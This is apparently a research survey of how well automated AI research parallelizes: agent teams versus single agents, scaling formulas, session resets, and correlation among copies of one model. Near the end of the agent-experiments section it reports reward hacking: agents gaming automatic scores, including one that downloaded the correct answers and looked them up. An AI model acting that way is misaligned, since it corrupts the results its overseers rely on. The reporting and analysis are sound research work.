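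After each experiment, the agent kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise undid it. This rule makes the search greedy, because it rejects any change that lowers accuracy, even one that would have led to a better network later. The agent never went back to an abandoned design. Late in the project, it wrote several times that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but each time it proposed another small variation.

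The agent's first successful idea, adding a standard processing layer to each block of the network, produced about 80 percent of the total gain on the first data set. Seven experiments on the training recipe and overall layout then brought small gains. In the next 29 experiments, only six changes helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent got past this plateau after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of its ideas that involved changing code rose from 5 to 76 percent. Several things changed at once, so access to papers may not explain all of the improvement, but the agent already had plenty of time to run experiments and seems to have lacked new options to try.

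Much of the chain could have run in parallel. In the first phase, the agent ran 42 experiments and kept 15 changes. Each rejected change left the network as it was, so the agent could have tested the next idea on the same network at the same time. Testing the same ideas in the same order would then have taken about 16 rounds of parallel experiments. In the last phase, the agent kept only 2 of 18 changes, which would have taken three rounds. These figures are somewhat too low because the agent also learned from its failures. It often increased a setting step by step until accuracy fell, then went back.

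Hardware would not have been much of an obstacle to running these experiments in parallel. The whole project used about 2,400 GPU-hours, an average of fewer than two GPUs at a time, and half of the substantive runs took less than about two and a half hours. The study didn't include a comparison in which several experiments ran at once, so it can't show how much clarity the researchers gained by waiting for each result.

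### When one evaluation takes weeks

These methods work best when a computer can score each candidate quickly and with little computing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should show small improvements instead of only success or failure. Checking a circle packing takes very little computing, but testing a new training method at full scale can take months. The table shows how long a search takes if every generation runs fully in parallel.

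| Time for one evaluation | 20 generations | 200 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 1.4 days |
| 2.5 hours | 2.1 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 day | 20 days | 6.6 months |
| 3 weeks | 1.2 years | 11.5 years |

A larger population shortens these times only if it lets the search use fewer generations. At λ = 0.84, cutting 200 generations to 20 takes about 15 times as many candidates in each generation and about one and a half times as many evaluations in total. At λ = 0.51, it takes about 90 times as many candidates in each generation and nine times as many evaluations in total. That may be feasible when an evaluation uses a few minutes of one processor, but it is not feasible when each one is a large training run.

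Developers can sometimes split an evaluation across machines. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating each AlphaEvolve candidate, but warn that slow evaluations limit how many changes can build on one another. If those 100 hours consist of many independent trials, a hundred machines can finish them in about an hour, but a training run can't be divided as freely.

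The other option is to score candidates on a smaller test. AlphaEvolve can test each program on easy cases first and send only the promising ones to harder cases. For new architectures, the easy case would be a small training run, whose result may not hold for a larger one. When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved to a larger network and a harder data set, three of its earlier decisions about training were wrong for the new setup, and it had to work out each one again.

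Better language models shorten the search by proposing fewer useless candidates. AlphaEvolve used fewer samples than FunSearch by a factor of hundreds or more. If each proposal is good enough, even a search with slow evaluations may need only a few generations.

People still have to decide what the computer should score, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months refining their problem descriptions. They discovered missing constraints by looking at what the search produced, then corrected the description and ran the search again. Faster scoring shortens each cycle, but the experts cannot write the next description until they have understood the last result.

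## Experiments comparing more AI agents with more time

The most direct way to measure how far parallel work can replace time is to compare one AI agent given many hours on a task with several agents given fewer hours on the same task. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. If eight agents do as well in three hours as one agent does in 24, dividing the work lost nothing. If eight agents beat one agent over the same 24 hours, the result shows only that extra computing helps, so the interpretation of each study depends on what it held equal.

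### Eight workers for three hours or one for a day

In *AIRA_2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's agent system of that name on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a data set. The system's score is the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten. Each worker is an agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3.0 and has its own H200 GPU. Whenever a worker is free, AIRA_2 gives it one or two of the better programs found so far and has it write an improved version. The scores below are averages over three runs of each competition.

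| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 workers making independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours, the same as one worker running for a day. The eight workers scored 59.9 and the single worker scored 56.8, so cutting the time eightfold did not lower the score, which corresponds to a parallelization exponent λ of at least 1. The standard errors are nearly four points, so the eight workers' lead could be chance. The lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single worker tends to get stuck refining one approach, while several workers try different changes to the same program.

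Extra workers soon stopped helping. Going from four workers to eight added three points at 3 hours and nothing at 72.

In the last row of the table, eight workers each started from scratch after every submission, and the system kept the best result. They did far better than a single worker at first but leveled off after about nine hours. By 72 hours they were less than two points ahead of one worker that had built on its own results. Eight workers that built on one another's results led the eight independent ones by 5.2 points at 3 hours and by 10.8 points at 72 hours.

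The independent workers missed improvements that depend on earlier results, such as those made in a competition on magnetic interactions between atoms. One worker there gave its model a second quantity to predict during training, and the score fell. The next worker saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze medal. A later worker added a data preparation method taken from a much weaker program, and the result eventually won gold.

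More time helped only when the scoring was reliable. When agents measured their own programs' performance, eight workers scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. One program contained a bug that reported a perfect result whatever the model predicted. A search that selects programs by their reported scores would never replace that program.

Better models also save time. Eight workers using the newer Gemini 3.1 reached 71.7 in three hours, while eight using Gemini 3.0 took a day to reach about the same score.

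### A formula for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the score P of N workers after t hours:

$$P=100\,\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N+1)$$

It fits the Gemini 3.0 results closely. For eight workers and three hours, g is 0.973 × 0.949 × 1.600 = 1.48, which gives a score of 59.6, compared with 59.9 in the experiment.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of C = N × t GPU-hours. Let x = 4.854N and y = 2.631t. Their product is constant, and setting the derivative of g to zero gives

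$$\frac{1+x}{x}\ln(1+x)=\frac{1+y}{y}\ln(1+y)$$

Both sides are the same increasing function, so x must equal y, and the best number of workers is √(2.631C/4.854). If the budget doubles, the best split has 1.4 times as many workers and 1.4 times as many hours. For 576 GPU-hours, the best split is 18 workers for 32 hours, but the formula predicts only half a point more than for eight workers and 72 hours.

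The next table shows how many workers the formula requires to match eight workers' 72-hour score in less time.

| Hours | Workers | GPU-hours | GPU-hours relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 | 576 | 1 |
| 24 | 21 | 510 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 86 | 770 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 4,300 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 670,000 | 670,000 | 1,170 |

Cutting 72 hours to three takes 180 times as many workers, which gives an average λ of 0.61. This happens to be close to the 0.6 that Forethought assumes for AI research. Most of the efficiency is lost at the shortest times. Going from 72 hours to nine takes a third more computing, while going from three hours to one takes over 150 times more.

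These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, because nobody tested more than eight workers. The formula also can't represent a hard limit on parallel work, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which the score approaches 100 as workers are added, however short the time. But some of the programs may have to train a model for several hours, and no number of workers could produce their results in one hour. The data may hint at a limit at 72 hours, where the formula predicts 74.4 for four workers and 78.0 for eight, but both groups scored about 76.

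The constant 4.854, which determines the effect of extra workers, may also hold for other models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept it for Gemini 3.1, refitted the other two constants to runs with one and two workers, and predicted the eight-worker scores with a typical error of 3.6 points.

### A hundred agents, alone or in teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compared independent agents with teams, holding the number of agents and their hours fixed. It used 12 tasks, from writing fast GPU programs to completing formal proofs, and an automatic scorer graded every submission. About 100 independent agents and ten teams of ten attempted each task. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours, or six on one cybersecurity task. Teammates could read and post notes on a shared forum but had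 no assigned roles.

The table gives the results for five of the tasks. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Task | Best of 10 single agents | One team of ten, on average | Best of 100 single agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| GPU program for an attention layer | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
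| Balancing load across GPUs | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| GPU program for generating text | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Taking the best result from k single agents had quickly diminishing returns. On every task, the best of 50 agents achieved at least 81 percent of the improvement that the best of 100 achieved. Ten teams of ten beat 100 single agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On four tasks, even an average team of ten did better than the best of 100 single agents.

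Sharing helped little on the text-generation task in the last row. Nearly every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little to share, and the single agents did better.

Wang and colleagues compared ten teams of ten agents with one team of 100 on four tasks, and the smaller teams scored 8 to 30 percent higher. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored lower than the best of 100 agents working alone. Average scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

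Copying is one likely cause. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads progress quickly through a small team but can make a large one converge on a single solution. The forum's design may also have contributed, because in the largest teams its index listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read. The evidence is limited, with only one or two runs of 100 agents per task.

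Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a single manager agent that assigned work and collected reports. On three tasks, these teams scored below both the forum teams and the independent agents at every budget. The manager added an unnecessary serial step, because workers had to wait for it and could learn of one another's results only through it.

### Testing the formula for the best of many attempts

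Wang and colleagues also tested the formula for the expected best of N attempts, which assumes normally distributed scores. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The expected best of 100 agents is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 81.7, and the measured figure was 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best of ten teams is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 92.1, and the measured figure was 95.1.

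The formula also explains why ten teams can beat 100 single agents. If scores vary as much among teams as among single agents, making a tenth as many attempts lowers the best score by only about one standard deviation. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or single agents would win on all but three tasks.

However, the formula often predicted scores that were too high. On nine of the 12 tasks, it predicted a higher score for the best of 100 agents than any agent achieved. On a task about placing advertisements on a grid, many runs failed badly, which lowered the mean and inflated the standard deviation. The formula therefore predicted a best score of 107, although the maximum possible was 100 and the actual best was 77.3. Forecasts that use the formula to estimate the value of many AI copies are probably too optimistic, even before allowing for copies that repeat one another's work.

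The advantage of teams also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams led at every budget on only three of eight tasks. Teams and single agents tied on three others, and single agents led by about a point on the formal proof. Teams have little room to improve on tasks where a single agent already scores close to the top.

### Why longer sessions added so little

Extra time helped only slightly on the network task, where the average agent's score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two independent agents running for six hours use the same total agent time as one running for 12, and the better of the two averaged 57.6. A team of two that could share notes reached 57.4, so the gain came from the second attempt rather than from communication. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on only one task, and they took the six-hour and 12-hour scores from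 the same 12-hour runs. An agent given only six hours might have paced itself differently.

The team scores show that the task still had much better solutions to find, so the agents must have been using their later hours badly.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent in a single long session, four independent agents, and a team of four that could read one another's programs and periodically started afresh. Each setup used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had the same total budget of $40 for the processor task and $20 for each of the others. Spending was held equal but time was not, so the four agents probably finished sooner than the one. The table gives averages over three runs.

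| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Team of four with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

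Four independent agents beat one on the first three tasks but did no better on the fourth, which is closest to the work of an AI company. In that task, the agent edits a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100. Three runs are too few to show whether language-model training is generally harder to divide among agents.

At each reset, the team discarded its conversations and every program except the best one. Four new agents then started from that program. To separate the effect of resets from that of teamwork, Tan and colleagues took searches that had stalled on the contest task and gave every agent 30 more proposals, either in the same session or after a reset. Continuing in the same session improved the score by 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Resetting improved it by 4.5 percent for one agent, 7.0 percent for four independent agents and 9.2 percent for the team, at a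 little over half the cost.

Resets helped because agents became more cautious as their sessions grew. The team's agents changed about 150 lines of code per proposal early in the contest task, but only 30 by the first reset. Their reasoning shrank to a quarter of its original length. On the processor task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing a program, almost always after declaring that they had reached a plateau. One agent said it had reached "the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles but later reached 1,644, and the team with resets reached 1,077.

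New agents don't see a long record of failures, so they try larger changes. In one run on the processor task, the team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a reset, an agent redesigned how the program read its data. The first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and the second only matched the earlier 1,201. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's program and reached 1,136. A rule that discards every change that doesn't immediately help would have discarded the redesign.

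Weak returns to longer sessions are therefore poor evidence that research doesn't need long chains of experiments. These agents benefited from more sequential work once somebody fixed how they used their own history. But the benefit shrank with each reset, and on the contest task it fell from 11.2 percent after the first to 1.7 percent after the third.

### Equal numbers of experiments

Another kind of study fixes the number of experiments and varies how the agent uses their results. METR's 2024 RE-Bench was an early benchmark that tracked research agents' scores over time, on seven hand-built tasks. But each agent used its own code editor and other tools, so it was hard to tell whether a better score came from the tools or from a better search.

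*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by giving six search strategies the same model (GPT-5.4), editor and scorer. Each strategy had 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, with three runs per task. The score is the improvement over a standard method as a share of the largest possible range.

| Strategy | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Several lines of work planned in advance, with no feedback between them | 0.132 |
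| One change at a time, kept only if it helps | 0.192 |
| Tree search with a written journal | 0.193 |
| One change at a time, then several branches after progress stalls | 0.208 |

The strategy in the first row writes a batch of ideas at the start and works on each separately, so a laboratory could run all of them in parallel. It scored about 31 percent lower than the next two, which used every result to choose the next experiment. That gap is a rough estimate of the performance lost by not waiting for results. Feedback didn't guarantee a high score, though, because a different tree search also scored only 0.132.

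Zou and colleagues designed the strategy in the last row after seeing the other results and tested it on the same tasks, so its small lead may not hold on other tasks. The reasoning behind it is plausible, because changing one thing at a time did best on tasks where small changes often help and came sixth of seven strategies on tasks where they seldom do. A team might therefore work in sequence while progress is steady and add parallel branches when progress stops.

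In one test of web research, waiting for each result before searching again gained nothing. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search engine. One could make one search per turn for up to 25 turns, and the other could make up to five searches per turn for up to five turns. On 150 questions, the first averaged 10.9 searches and answered 47.3 percent correctly. The second averaged 10.5 searches in 2.5 turns and answered 51.3 percent correctly. The difference of six questions could easily be luck, but the second agent lost little by reading its results in batches. An agent can usually list several useful searches before seeing any results, but it can't always do the same with experiments.

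In robotics, parallel exploration has also saved time. The figures here, from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), come from one task, in which coding agents try things out in an environment and then write a program for making toast. Two agents using OpenAI's Codex took 9.2 hours to match the score that one agent reached in 14.2 hours, which implies a λ of about 0.63. Four agents using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while one with a larger budget scored 63.3 in 13.7 hours.

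### What sharing results adds

A simple calculation shows why sharing matters most in long chains. Suppose a game has six levels and each agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each one. A single agent finishes the game 1.6 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is 7.6 percent, because one of them still has to pass all six levels by itself. If the five share every solution, all of them can move on as soon as one of them passes a level, and they finish 83 percent of the time. It would take about 111 independent agents to do as well.

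*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this effect in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The 25 games tested have six to ten levels each, and later levels build on what the player has learned in earlier ones. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same limit on actions per level, and teammates shared findings in a common log. Teams of three solved 4.6 percent of games, about as many as 13 independent agents would. Teams of five solved 8.0 percent, which would take 33 independent agents.

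Most of the gain came from a few games. In one, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while teams of five won 65 percent of the time. The teams generated nearly twice as much text as the same number of independent agents, but they needed less total text to reach any success rate above 1 percent.

The pattern continued in longer tasks. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits, with a required accuracy of 99.4 percent. As a team, they reduced it to 1,957 bytes. The best independent agent reached 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known human design was 2,461 bytes. The team combined improvements from several members, including ideas from failed attempts.

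Sharing slowed the teams at first because they spent part of their early effort on coordination, and independent agents were ahead in the games until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Sharing also needs a trustworthy measure of progress. On a set of programming tasks where agents could not reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues think a clear score lets agents adopt another agent's work only when it is an improvement.

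How much extra agents help depends heavily on whether they can see one another's results. A few agents that shared results often achieved what would have taken many more working separately, and in AIRA_2 eight workers did as well as one worker given eight times as many hours. When agents didn't share results, adding more of them helped early on but later made almost no difference. A laboratory can't get the benefit of sharing by starting all its experiments at once, because agents can share only the results they already have.

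### How short the tasks are

These experiments lasted between a few hours and four days, and most individual trials were far shorter. A validation run in *FML-bench* takes at most 40 minutes. On Wang and colleagues' network task, agents could submit a program every two minutes, which allows up to 360 scored attempts in 12 hours. On their slowest task, agents could submit one every 36 minutes, which allows up to 20 attempts in the same time. If each attempt took nine days, 20 in a row would take six months, and 360 would take almost nine years.

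The agents therefore had plenty of rounds left even when experimenters gave them fewer hours. Cutting the time from 24 hours to three may hurt results only a little if three hours still allow many rounds of trial and error. An AI company with three months and experiments that each take several weeks has only a few rounds to begin with, so cutting the number further could hurt results far more, as the lower rows of the AIRA_2 extrapolation suggest.

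The tests may be too short to show what long searches can do. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of automated research rarely run long enough to show whether progress continues, and reports runs of up to a billion tokens. When one earlier system worked on a GPU program, its last improvement came after 231 million tokens.

Nearly all the tasks also came with an automatic score, and agents sometimes find ways to raise such scores without doing the task as intended. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA_2 on 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They checked the programs and found that five of the 11 had unfair advantages, including one that had downloaded the correct answers and looked them up. Thousands of parallel agents would require far more of this checking, and each check would have to finish before other agents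 could safely build on the result.

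## Whether copies of one model explore different ideas

A company that runs fifty AI researchers gains little if all fifty propose the same experiment. Human colleagues differ in training, habits and hunches, but copies of one model share weights and, if given the same instructions, start with the same information. The value of running many copies at once therefore depends on idea correlation, their tendency to propose the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

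### Where the sameness comes from

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random. Those probabilities depend only on the model's weights and the context, which is the text so far. Two copies with the same weights and context therefore draw from the same distribution, and their outputs differ only by chance. Developers can flatten the distribution so that unlikely tokens come up more often, but if they flatten it too much, the text stops making sense.

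Random variation between copies is enough to produce a good idea that is only somewhat unusual. Suppose half of all copies propose the same obvious experiment and one in a hundred proposes a better one. With about 300 copies, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one proposes the better experiment. If only one copy in 10,000 would propose it, a company needs about 30,000 copies for the same chance, and about 15,000 of them will propose the obvious experiment. Writing 30,000 proposals takes much less compute than running the experiments, and the company can delete the repeats first. It still has to identify the rare good idea among the remaining proposals or test them all.

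Training a model to have better ideas can make its ideas less varied. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose improvements to two training programs and tested them automatically. They then used reinforcement learning to train one model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well. The average idea improved but the best did not, because the model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. This training would not have helped a company that runs many attempts and keeps only the best one.

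### Counting repeated ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made an early measurement of how often a model repeats its ideas. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, such as how to make language models more factual. Each prompt included ten related papers, picked at random from a longer list, and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. A program compared every idea with the earlier ones and counted it as a duplicate if their similarity was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the one before, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually leveled off.

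If progress depended only on the number of different ideas, 4,000 requests would be worth 200 times as much as one. That gives an average parallelization exponent λ of 0.64, within the range that growth modelers use. This average overstates the value of later requests, because by the end another thousand would have added almost nothing.

In the same study, 79 experts rated ideas without knowing who had written them, and judged the model's ideas more novel than those of 49 human researchers. So an idea can be new to the field even if the model proposes it repeatedly.

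Letting the model search for new information between attempts helped somewhat. *Nova* (2024) describes a system that alternates between planning and searching for related work, and reports that it produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as it did without this step. All these figures come from 2024 models, so they probably don't hold exactly for current ones.

### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured sameness more broadly, collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote the same nine-word motto.

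These numbers look less alarming when compared with a better baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They reanalyzed answers from the original study and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

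| Pair of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same request, from different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same request, from the same model | Usually above 0.8 |

Part of the effect survives this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90 percent compared time to a river and 4.5 percent to a thief, the next most common comparison. Neither study had a human comparison group. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be about as similar to each other.

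The correction also casts doubt on the 2024 count of duplicate ideas, which used the same threshold of 0.8. Some of the 3,800 discarded ideas may have been different but similarly worded. But Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a different measure of similarity and set the threshold after reading pairs of ideas themselves, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to their count.

Copies can share errors as well as ideas. Tan and colleagues cite work by Wynn and colleagues (2025) in which debating agents adopted an incorrect majority view, and work by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which teams of identical agents stopped improving as their outputs became correlated.

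### What correlation costs

The cost of correlation depends on whether a company averages its copies' opinions or keeps the best of their results.

Take averaging first. Suppose that n copies each estimate how much a new training method will help at full scale. Each estimate has variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

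The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the n copies are worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between copies' errors is ρ = 0.1, averaging the estimates of ten copies is as accurate as averaging 5.3 independent estimates, and averaging those of a hundred copies is as accurate as averaging 9.2. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 10, because averaging cancels the errors that copies make separately but not the error they share.

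Now suppose that N copies each attempt a solution and the company keeps the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution and all pairs are equally correlated, each score consists of a shared part and an individual part:

$$X_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Y_i\right)$$

Z and all the Yᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Z is the same for every copy, so it raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on which is highest. Its average is zero, so the expected best score is

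$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right]=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;a_N$$

where a_N is the expected largest of N independent standard normal variables, roughly √(2 ln N). Correlation reduces the gain from searching by a fixed factor, but the gain keeps growing with N.

| Correlation ρ | Independent estimates that 1,000 copies are worth | Expected gain from the best of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.24σ |
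| 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.07σ |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.29σ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.02σ |

A correlation of 0.1 removes 99 percent of the value of a thousand opinions but only 5 percent of the gain from a thousand attempts. Stronger correlation, however, greatly increases the number of attempts a search needs. Matching N independent attempts takes roughly N^(1/(1−ρ)) attempts with correlation ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a company needs about a million copies to do as well as a thousand independent researchers.

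The search formula applies when an experiment or a program can reliably score every attempt, while the averaging formula applies when copies have to judge something they can't test, such as whether an improvement in a small model will survive in a large one. Better predictions are one of the few ways to shorten a chain of slow experiments. If ρ is 0.1, averaging the predictions of a million copies is no better than averaging those of ten independent forecasters of the same ability. A company could tolerate fairly similar copies in work with quick, cheap tests, but similarity is a bigger problem when each experiment takes weeks, because that is when the company has to rely most on judgment.

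Neither formula comes with a measured value of ρ for AI research. The similarity scores above are based on wording and subject matter, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a correlation of 0.8.

The σ in the search formula includes variation in the shared part. Wang and colleagues measured how widely 100 agents' scores varied on one task, but all the agents ran on the same model, so their standard deviation already leaves that variation out. Multiplying it by √(1−ρ) would count the correlation twice. The individual part can be small in a strong model. In their experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so more runs added little. For the same price, teams of a much smaller Qwen model did better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks.

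### When every copy misses the same idea

Adding copies doesn't help find an idea if the model gives that idea almost no chance in a given context. The normal distribution doesn't capture this, because under it any copy could reach any score with enough luck.

For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a blind spot and never proposes the idea a project needs. Otherwise, each copy has a 1 percent chance of proposing it. The chance that at least one copy proposes the idea is then about 80 percent, whether there are a thousand copies or a million. With ten different models and a hundred copies of each, the chance would be 99.9 percent if the models' blind spots were independent. The similarity between models' answers suggests that the blind spots overlap and that this figure is too high.

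New results can help copies of a model think of an idea they had all missed, because the results change the context of every copy that reads them. Getting those results takes another round of experiments, so a project becomes more sequential when its copies are similar. Si and colleagues found a benefit from such rounds when they had GPT-5 propose ideas for training a small language model, 80 at a time. Batches that GPT-5 wrote after seeing earlier results soon did much better than the same number of ideas written without them.

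More batches did not always produce better ideas. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over ten batches, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stalled early. On a second task, teaching a model to solve mathematics problems, Sonnet found a simpler training rule that worked well and built on it in every later batch, but it reached its best score in the third batch. The best recipe any of the three models found for the language-model task cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but people competing on a public leaderboard had already cut it to about 2.1 minutes.

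### Anthropic's parallel researchers

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship program tested whether it helps to start copies in different directions, and got different answers.

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Each copy worked in its own environment and shared its findings on a forum.

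Each member of one team received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. That team reached a score of 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work. A second team received no directions, and its members soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this second team made much less progress, though it still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

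Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas before the experiments began. This worked much worse than vague directions. The list leaned heavily toward self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded reasonable failed in practice, and copies that had committed to them wasted compute they could have redirected after the first bad results. A company that tries to replace a chain of experiments with one large batch would have to write such a list in advance.

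In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of five copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, such as stopping a small model from flattering its users. The copies again converged. On the flattery problem, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers. On another problem, 95 percent used the same general type of training. In both cases the copies followed the approach that dominated the published research, which they could all read.

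Chen and colleagues then tested whether different starting points would help with jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven with a single human idea shared by all five members, and seven with five different human ideas, one per member. To measure variety, the researchers sorted every method into one of eight families and calculated the entropy of each team's recent methods, which is 0 bits if they all belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread equally across all eight.

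Teams with five different ideas began with methods about as varied as an equal mix of 3.7 families (an entropy of 1.9 bits). Teams with one shared idea began at 2.8 families (1.5 bits). This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs, both kinds of team and the unguided teams were near 1.3 families (0.4 bits). The unguided teams had slightly higher final scores, but the differences were too small to tell the three kinds of team apart.

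The second result is stronger evidence because that study had seven teams of each kind. The first had only one of each, so luck may explain part of its large gap. The instructions also differed. Wen and colleagues gave the copies broad directions and left them to work out their own ideas, while Chen and colleagues gave them specific ideas that they could abandon after a fair trial.

Convergence can also be a sensible response to evidence. The copies in the second study could see a leaderboard of everyone's methods, and on two of the ten problems they switched to a different type of training when it began to score better. A team that tries several approaches and then concentrates on the best loses less by converging than one that never tried the others. Averaged over the ten problems, variety fell only slightly during a run, but most teams settled on a single approach partway through, while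 three kept exploring to the end. Teams that explored more broadly did not make more progress. On average, teams reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

But each training run took only about 30 minutes, and a team could test roughly 150 methods on a problem, so starting with a narrow range of ideas did it little harm. A team whose experiments take three weeks may have time for only a few rounds, and would probably benefit more from variety in the first.

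### Making copies differ

Assigning directions takes almost no effort, so a company can try it even though the evidence is mixed. Using several different models is a more obvious remedy. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not produce real variety, because models from different companies may share training data and methods. Their warning is less convincing given the baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues. The least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, which is about the same as the baseline for answers with different ideas.

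Models also have different strengths in research. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 found the best recipe for training a small language model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which spent more of its effort adjusting settings, found the best method for mathematics. But each model ran only one search per task, and nobody compared a team of different models with an equally large team of copies of one model.

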